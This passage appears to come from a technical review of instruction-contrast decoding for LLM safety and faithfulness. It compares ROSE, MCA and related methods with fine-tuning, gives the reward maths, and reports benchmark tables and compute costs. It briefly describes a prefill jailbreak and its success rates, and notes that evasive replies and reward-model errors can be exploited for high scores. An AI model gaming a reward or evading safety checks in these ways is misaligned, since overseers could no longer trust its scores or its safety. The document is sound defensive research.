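The filter problem doesn't apply to ROSE as published, which has no filter and always takes the top token. A general bias toward one kind of answer is a more serious concern, because a tendency to deny things would raise TruthfulQA scores, just as a tendency to say "yes" can raise POPE scores. Zhong and colleagues' random-words instruction is the closest text equivalent of the noise test, and it produced most of the gain on CValues but none on SafetyBench. A similar control on TruthfulQA would show how much of ROSE's most consistent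 gain depends on the meaning of the negative instruction.

Bi and colleagues' own method for images avoids some of these problems. It contrasts attention maps, which record how much weight the model gives to each part of an image, and then crops the image to the parts most relevant to the question. They used greedy decoding throughout. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on POPE rose from 83.6% to 89.0%, but they don't report how often it answered "yes". A bias towards "yes" couldn't explain its rise from 47.8% to 58.2% on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images.

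### Models and tasks still to test

The newest models Si and colleagues tested were the Llama 3.1 family, released in July 2024, and the newest text model Bi and colleagues tested was Qwen2.5-7B, released that September. Qi and colleagues tested related contrasts on Qwen3-8B, from 2025, but those were designed to adjust refusals and didn't pair a helpful assistant with a harmful one. These experiments don't show how such a pair would affect later and more capable models. Outsiders can't easily test closed models, because the method needs the logits for the whole vocabulary under both instructions.

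Another gap is the lack of tests on models that reason at length before answering. Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode seems to have more room for improvement. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* reports that only 41.9% of its HarmBench replies were safe without a safety prompt and 89.6% with the better one, but these figures are for prompting alone, without contrasting positive and negative instructions. ROSE's replies on MT-Bench averaged about 330 to 360 tokens, whereas a chain of reasoning can run to thousands. Because both copies of the context would contain the same reasoning, the opposing instructions might have less and less influence on the next token, and the contrast could fade before the model answers.

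Si and colleagues list tool-using agents as future work. They suggest applying the contrast only when the agent writes its final output, which would leave its plans and tool calls unsteered.

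## How does it compare with fine-tuning on the same objectives?

In the most direct comparison so far, reinforcement learning raised Llama-2-7B's reward scores several times as much as instruction contrast did. On Phi-2, a smaller model, instruction contrast did slightly better. It also improved most models that had already been fine-tuned. None of the experiments below compares it with the same model fine-tuned for honesty, so it is still unclear which works better for that trait.

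### A reward made from two prompts

Preference training usually rewards a model for good replies and charges it for drifting away from its original predictions. It maximises

average reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability/original probability) over the new model's replies. The number β sets the price of drifting. One model does best on this objective:

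new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β)

This follows from moving the reward inside the logarithm, which turns the objective into −β times the average of log(new probability/(original probability × exp(reward/β))). Up to a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence of the new model from the model in the formula, so the objective is highest when the two are identical. If one reply scores 1 point higher than another and β is 0.5, ideal training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by e², or about 7.4. DPO starts from the same formula.

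The guidance form of instruction contrast has the same shape:

P+ × (P+/P-)^w = P+ × exp(w × log(P+/P-))

Here the "original model" is the model under the positive instruction, the reward is log(P+/P-), and β is 1/w. A gamma of 0.5 corresponds to a β of 1, and a gamma of 0.8 to a β of 0.25. The method needs no trained reward model, because the language model computes the reward from its two predictions. Any gain can be split into the effect of the positive instruction, which changes the starting point, and the effect of the contrast, which adds the reward.

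### Where the likeness ends

The training formula applies to whole replies, but decoding rescales the probabilities at every token. Suppose a reply opens with "I" or "The", each with a probability of 50% under both instructions. After "The", the predictions are always the same under both instructions. After "I", "can't" has a probability of 90% and "can" 10% under the positive instruction, and the reverse is true under the negative one.

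With w at 1, the contrast leaves the opening word at 50–50, since both instructions give the same predictions for it. If the reply opens with "I", the contrast makes "can't" almost certain as the next word. Ideal training with the same reward would make the model open with "I" 89% of the time, because that word leads to a high reward one token later. Training can therefore teach a model to choose early words that lead to a good reply, whereas the contrast acts only at tokens where the two predictions already differ.

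Looking ahead also has a drawback, because training on this reward could make replies longer for no good reason. Under the positive instruction, each new token adds, on average, a little more evidence for that instruction, so a longer reply tends to have a higher total reward. The contrast is less likely to lengthen replies this way because it never adds up the reward over a whole reply.

An important difference between the methods is the source of the reward. Fine-tuning on HH-RLHF uses about 160,000 human comparisons, and a person making one can notice a false date or a veiled insult that the model would miss. Decoding-time steering uses the ratio P+/P-, a reply's probability under the positive prompt divided by its probability under the negative one, which reflects only the differences that the two prompts bring out. Two replies with the same ratio get the same reward, however strongly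 people prefer one.

Real training falls short of the formula as well. PPO only approximates the best model, and reward models make mistakes that training can exploit.

### Against SFT and PPO

Fu and colleagues compared their version of the contrast, MCA, with both kinds of training. They ran SFT on the preferred replies in each dataset, then used the result as the starting point for PPO. The table gives the mean of the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards:

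| Setting | Llama-2-7B, HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7B, SafeRLHF | Phi-2, HH-RLHF | Phi-2, SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Contrast | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| SFT | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| SFT and contrast | 0.65 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| PPO | 2.73 | 1.29 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| PPO and contrast | 2.83 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 1.25 |

Fu and colleagues trained a separate PPO model for each trait and steered towards one trait at a time, so these means don't describe a single model that is both helpful and harmless.

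On HH-RLHF, PPO raised Llama-2-7B's mean score by 2.58, while contrasting the positive and negative instructions raised it by 0.35. The gap was widest for harmlessness, where PPO raised the score from −0.17 to 2.77 and the contrast raised it to −0.03. This Llama-2-7B is a base model with no chat training, so it may not have followed the two instructions well enough to produce a useful difference.

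On Phi-2, the contrast improved HH-RLHF scores slightly more than PPO did, by 0.33 against 0.27. The contrast's gain was almost the same as on Llama-2-7B, but PPO's was much smaller than the 2.58 it achieved there. PPO is hard to tune, and it started from an SFT model that scored below the base model, so a poor training run could explain the result. The result therefore isn't good evidence that the contrast can replace preference training in small models.

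The contrast beat SFT alone in all four columns. SFT only imitates the replies that people preferred, and a preferred reply may be the better of two bad ones. On SafeRLHF, SFT cut Phi-2's helpfulness score from 1.66 to 0.87.

The large jump from adding the contrast to SFT on SafeRLHF may be unreliable, because Fu and colleagues report identical scores for Llama-2-7B and Phi-2 in that setting: 1.80 for helpfulness, 0.52 for harmlessness and 1.16 for the mean. A copying error seems more likely than two models matching on all three scores, so at least one of the 1.16 means may be wrong.

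Reward models helped to produce MCA's prompts and also scored the results. PPO presumably benefited more from this overlap, since it optimises a reward directly over many updates. A very high score can therefore overstate the quality of the replies. The evasive reply "Hi there." to the ice-pick question scored well for harmlessness, so a model could get a high harmlessness score by dodging every question. Someone would have to read the PPO replies to find out whether this happened.

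Using reward models also weakens the claim that MCA avoids training. MCA doesn't change the language model's weights, but somebody still has to collect preferences and train a reward model for each trait. Writing the positive and negative instructions by hand avoids this work.

Fu and colleagues also added MCA to three existing methods that train models for several traits at once, and this extended the trade-off curves of all three.

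### Against safety tuning

Zhong and colleagues used CValues to compare ROSE with fine-tuned models related to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. These included Alpaca, which had only instruction tuning, and Safety-LLaMA, which had the same instruction tuning plus safety tuning. Every model received the positive instruction.

Safety-LLaMA scored 72.55% without the contrast, and Alpaca scored 72.49% with it, a difference of about one question. With both safety tuning and the contrast, the score was 74.53%. If the two gains were independent, the score would have been about 76%, so safety tuning and the contrast probably correct some of the same answers.

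General instruction tuning made a bigger difference than the contrast, since the base model with the contrast scored almost 6 points below Alpaca without it. Meta's chat model, which was trained with SFT and RLHF, scored higher without the contrast than Safety-LLaMA did with it. RLHF may not be the only cause, because Meta also used different instruction data.

This comparison favours the contrast between instructions, because Zhong and colleagues tuned its strength on the same questions. The multiple-choice format also favours it, since safety tuning mainly teaches a model how to write its replies.

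### Two small edits to the weights

On SafeEdit, Bi and colleagues included two methods that change weights. FT-L fine-tunes a single layer. DINM finds the layers most responsible for toxic replies and edits them using one example. The table shows the share of attack prompts that received a safe reply:

| Model | Unmodified | FT-L | DINM | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 40.59% | 42.52% | 90.00% | 96.67% |
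| Llama-3-8B | 12.15% | 11.70% | 99.26% | 95.26% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.85% | 10.67% | 35.78% | 38.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.63% | 12.30% | 26.74% | 76.00% |

DINM's win on Llama-3-8B probably doesn't mean that the model's answers became safer. Fluency fell from 7.46 to 1.50, which suggests that the model was repeating itself, and a classifier can easily mark repetitive text as safe. On Mistral-7B, DINM came within 3 points of the contrast.

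Neither FT-L nor DINM is a good substitute for preference training. FT-L hardly changed the results, and on two models it made them worse. DINM learns from one example, while preference training uses thousands and can adjust every layer. The decoding method also had a safety instruction in its prompt at test time. Bi and colleagues don't report results for the edited models with the same instruction, so part of the gap may come from the prompt.

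The unmodified models had already been trained extensively, and Llama-2-7B's training included RLHF for safety. Its 40.59% result without a safety prompt shows how well that training held up against the attacks. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a prompt and a contrast can add to training than that they can replace it.

### Training for context-faithfulness

For helpfulness in Bi and colleagues' narrow sense, there was already an obvious fine-tuning method to compare against. *Context-DPO* (2024), an earlier paper also led by Bi, introduced ConFiQA, one of the three benchmarks in the later experiments. It used ConFiQA to build pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then trained models on them with DPO. The trained models followed the supplied text significantly more often, without losing their general ability to write.

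Bi and colleagues cite this work and use its benchmark, but they don't include its trained models in their comparison. Comparing the two papers' scores wouldn't show which method works better, because a model trained on ConFiQA has already been trained on that kind of question, whereas the contrast involves no such training. A fair test would use the same models and prompts, with questions from a source other than ConFiQA.

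Steering and fine-tuning both have little room to improve on prompting on ConFiQA, since a good prompt alone already made the four models give the supplied answer 83% to 91% of the time.

*Context-DPO* reports that context-faithfulness tends to fall as models get larger and their training more refined, although it calls for more experiments to confirm this. Bi and colleagues also found that larger or more heavily trained models were less accurate when given new facts through the prompt. Adding the contrast raised accuracy at every model size.

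Newer training methods need less human labour. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CANOE, which generates short questions automatically and trains with reinforcement learning. A program computes the three rewards from fixed rules, so nobody has to label preferences or train a reward model. CANOE improved faithfulness across 11 tasks and beat GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models. This weakens one of the main arguments for steering at decoding time, that training data costs too much.

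### Against a trained corrector

*SDA* (Xia and Deng, 2026) makes a broader comparison. Its method uses the guidance form, with the model's prediction without an instruction as the negative. GPT-4.1 first rates an ordinary reply from 0 to 100, and a low rating makes the contrast stronger. The method also lowers the sampling temperature at tokens where the two predictions differ greatly.

The trained method in the comparison was Aligner-7B, a separate model that rewrites another model's replies. Its developers trained it on 50,000 items, with questions and corrected answers from HH-RLHF and similar sources. Xia and Deng tested both methods on eight open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies. They report a win margin, which is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

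SDA led Aligner by about 70 points on helpfulness and 29 on honesty, and trailed by an average of 1 point on harmlessness. On the harmlessness test sets, SDA led by 8 to 13 points on each for the three Llama 2 chat models, which had thorough safety training, but trailed by 17 and 25 on Vicuna-7B, which had much less. This would fit if the contrast strengthens caution that a model already has, while a trained corrector like Aligner can add caution that the model lacks.

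The helpfulness and honesty margins are harder to interpret. SDA gave the model an instruction describing the wanted behaviour, and Xia and Deng don't test that instruction with ordinary decoding, so the margins include any effect the instruction had on its own. GPT-4.1 both set the steering strength and judged the final replies. Aligner also differs from fine-tuning because it rewrites finished text instead of changing the model that wrote it.

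### Using the same pair for training

A pair of instructions can also produce training data. Yang and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, proposed a method with four steps:

1. For each user request, the model writes one reply under the positive instruction and another under the negative one.
2. The procedure labels the first reply as preferred, without asking a person or a model to check.
3. A copy of the same model learns from these pairs to predict which reply is preferred, and so becomes a reward model.
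4. PPO trains the original model to earn a high reward.

The usual way to collect preferences is to generate two replies from the same prompt and have someone choose the better one. Those replies are often very similar, which makes the choice difficult. Generating them from opposite instructions makes them differ more, and the reply to the positive instruction is labeled as better without anyone having to choose.

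RLCD turns out to learn the same reward that the contrast uses. Suppose a reward model has to tell which of two replies, a and b, came from the positive instruction. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of a are

(P+(a)/P-(a)) ÷ (P+(b)/P-(b))

Standard reward models express these odds as exp(reward of a − reward of b). The two expressions match if the reward of a reply is log(P+/P-), so a perfect reward model with enough data would learn exactly this reward. PPO then optimizes toward the original model multiplied by (P+/P-)^(1/β).

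RLCD starts from the model without any instruction, whereas the decoding-time contrast starts from the model given the positive instruction. RLCD also rewards whole replies, so it can learn openings that lead to good endings. It requires training, but the trained model needs neither prompt and runs at normal speed.

RLCD also inherits the weaknesses of the prompt pair. If the negative instruction makes replies shorter or ruder as well as more harmful, the reward model will learn to reward length and politeness. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) adds that the reply labelled as preferred is sometimes the worse one, because a model may misunderstand an instruction and sampling is random. Its method therefore uses a pair of prompts a second time, to score the replies after the model has written them. It then replaces the reward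 model and PPO with DPO, which the paper describes as more stable and efficient.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains a contrast into the weights, but it is one between a safety-trained Llama 3.1 model and its base version rather than between prompts. An attack that wrote the first four tokens of a compliant reply for the model worked 47.5% of the time. Penalising tokens that the base model preferred cut this to 0.2%, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.0% to 66.8%.

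Running two models for every token was too expensive for practical use, so they trained a single model to imitate a combined prediction:

1.2 × logit of the safety-trained model − 0.2 × logit of the base model

This is the guidance form with w = 0.2. The training also penalised tokens that the base model favoured. Across Llama and Qwen models, it reduced the success of attacks by 48% to 98%. The imitation step needs only two sets of logits, so it should also work with a pair of instructions, but Bach and colleagues didn't test this.

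### The running cost

Fine-tuning costs a lot once, while instruction contrast costs a little with every reply. Si and colleagues, at CISPA, timed whole replies to MT-Bench questions from Llama-2-7B on one A100 graphics processor:

| Setting | Seconds per reply | Tokens per reply | Milliseconds per token | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.62 | 324 | 27 | 26.4 GB |
| Safety prompt alone | 8.45 | 300 | 28 | 26.5 GB |
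| ROSE | 19.31 | 356 | 54 | 27.4 GB |

ROSE took 2.2 times as long as the plain model. Most of the increase came from the second pass and the rest from longer replies. The time per token doubled, slightly more than the 1.65- to 1.79-fold increase that Bi and colleagues measured. Memory use rose by only 1 GB because both passes share the same weights.

A fine-tuned model runs at the same speed as the plain model, so ROSE uses about 10.7 more seconds of processor time per reply. If a fine-tuning run takes eight processors 12 hours, or 345,600 processor-seconds, ROSE's extra processing would exceed that after about 32,000 replies (345,600 / 10.7). A busy chat service could generate that many within a day.

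Servers usually generate many replies at once. If this makes each reply 20 times cheaper, the break-even point rises to about 650,000 replies. New training data, if needed, would raise it further. At an assumed $1 per human comparison and $2 per processor-hour, 10,000 comparisons cost as much as 5,000 processor-hours. That would pay for the contrast on another 1.7 million replies, or about 34 million with the cheaper serving.

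The calculation applies to one fixed policy. An operator with one stable policy and heavy traffic would do better to train, but one who changes the policy every month, or serves 50 customers with different rules, may have to pay for training many times. An operator who switches to fine-tuning can also use ROSE to write the training examples. At 19.31 seconds each, it could write 10,000 replies in about 54 processor-hours, even one at a time. Si and colleagues recommend using methods like this to produce training data.

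### Access, reversal and control

Users of a closed model generally can't get the logits that the contrast needs, and Si and colleagues advise them to rely on prompts. Xia and Deng suggest estimating a closed model's token probabilities indirectly, but leave that to future work. Fine-tuning requires the weights, unless the provider offers it as a service.

Si and colleagues say that methods like the contrast are easy to change, which helps when a new jailbreak appears. The operator can respond without retraining, test the change on some of the traffic and withdraw it if it causes trouble. They also point out that one model can follow different rules for different customers, such as stricter refusals in a regulated industry. With fine-tuning, each set of rules may need its own training run and weights.

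An ordinary system prompt has all of these advantages too. It is just as easy to change or withdraw, can differ for every customer, works with closed models and added almost nothing to the time per token in the CISPA test. Flexibility compared with training therefore doesn't justify the contrast's second pass, which is worthwhile only if it improves on the prompt. In the independent test, the second pass would have given the operator better multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA but fewer refusals of direct harmful requests, for twice the computation.

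Easy reversal is a weakness when someone other than the developer runs the model. If a company publishes its weights, they include any fine-tuning, but the contrast between paired instructions works only if the person who downloads the model chooses to use it. Further training can weaken a fine-tuned model's safety, but that takes more effort than leaving out a second prompt.
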